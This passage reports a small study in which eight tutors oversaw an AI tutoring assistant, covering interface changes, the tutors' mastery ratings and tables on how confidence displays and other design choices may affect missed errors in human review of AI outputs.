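| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose chats by features such as length | Seven valued the control, but the task remained repetitive |
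| Save for later | Let tutors set a chat aside | One used it to discuss chats with colleagues |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own comments | Tutors valued it, and one wanted feedback more often and sooner |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post chats on a shared discussion page | It created a sense of community |
| Student messaging | Let tutors send a message to an anonymous student, who could not reply | Some found it a more direct way to intervene, but it did little to connect them with students |
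| Change in the AI's behaviour | Revised the assistant's instructions once, using themes from the tutors' comments | Tutors valued seeing an effect but wanted continuing improvements |

Ratings of mastery rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. Between weeks 5 and 9, before the changes, they had risen for only one tutor and fallen for some. This timing suggests the changes helped, though more experience or the approaching end of the course could also have contributed. The mastery questions covered whether tutors got information about their performance, received feedback from others and had clear goals. The feedback inbox directly provided some of this, so higher ratings don't necessarily mean tutors felt less tense.

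At the second workshop, all eight tutors raised concerns about their impact, despite the higher ratings. One said "actual improvements in the responses" were missing. The tutors' comments had changed the assistant only once, so a better screen could not have shown them much impact.

Other ratings were mixed. Tutors' ratings of how stimulating the task was became more varied, so the changes may have helped some more than others. All but one tutor rated the task as equally or less relational than before, although tutors had praised peer sharing. Faas and colleagues suggest that this feature made tutors more aware of the contact they were missing. Tutors also rated the task as somewhat less tolerable, perhaps because they had more work of their own at the end of term. The tolerability rating combined the question closest to tension, about being under constant pressure, with questions about conflicting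 expectations and interference with home life.

None of the six changes was a confidence display. A sample of eight is too small for statistical tests, and the study introduced all the changes together with no comparison group, so it can't show whether any of them raised mastery, or which ones did. Its evidence about feelings comes mainly from what tutors said in the meetings and workshops.

Those discussions also showed that the tutors had no agreed standard for how the assistant should behave. One tutor realised they had criticised something in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can make such disagreements visible, but somebody in charge has to decide what the AI ought to do. Similarly, feedback on corrected grades would not reassure a tutor much if the marking guide didn't make clear which corrections were right.

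Changes that make oversight more enjoyable can also lead to missed errors. A tutor who chooses the most interesting conversations may overlook serious mistakes in dull ones. Some tutors liked learning from the assistant's answers, but Faas and colleagues warn that this could make the tutors' judgement depend on the system they are supposed to assess. Feedback also takes time to prepare and read. Somebody has to check all nine of a tutor's corrections before telling them that eight were right.

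The table marks how far researchers have tested each design choice. "Tested on affect" includes even loose evidence about how people felt.

| Design choice | What it should change | Possible cost in missed errors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages or scores per case | Amount to read, or time spent finding doubtful cases | An average doesn't show which outputs to check | Tested only on performance or reliance |
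| Numbers, frequencies, words or colours | Effort needed to understand a score | Broad colour bands can hide doubtful outputs | Tested only on performance or reliance, apart from one workload comparison |
| "80% sure" or "20% chance of error" | Whether the reviewer sees a challenge or a threat | Reassuring wording may reduce checking | Untested |
| Sorting and filtering by confidence | Time and a clear place to stop | Confident errors go out unread | Untested |
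| A forced delay before AI advice | Independent judgement | May reduce missed errors, but takes more effort | Tested on affect, but only on how pleasant people found it |
| Reviewer's choice of when to see scores | Control | Some reviewers may never see the warnings | Untested |
| Feedback on the effect of interventions | Clarity about the role and a sense of competence | Takes time away from checking | Tested on affect, but only through comments and job ratings from eight tutors |
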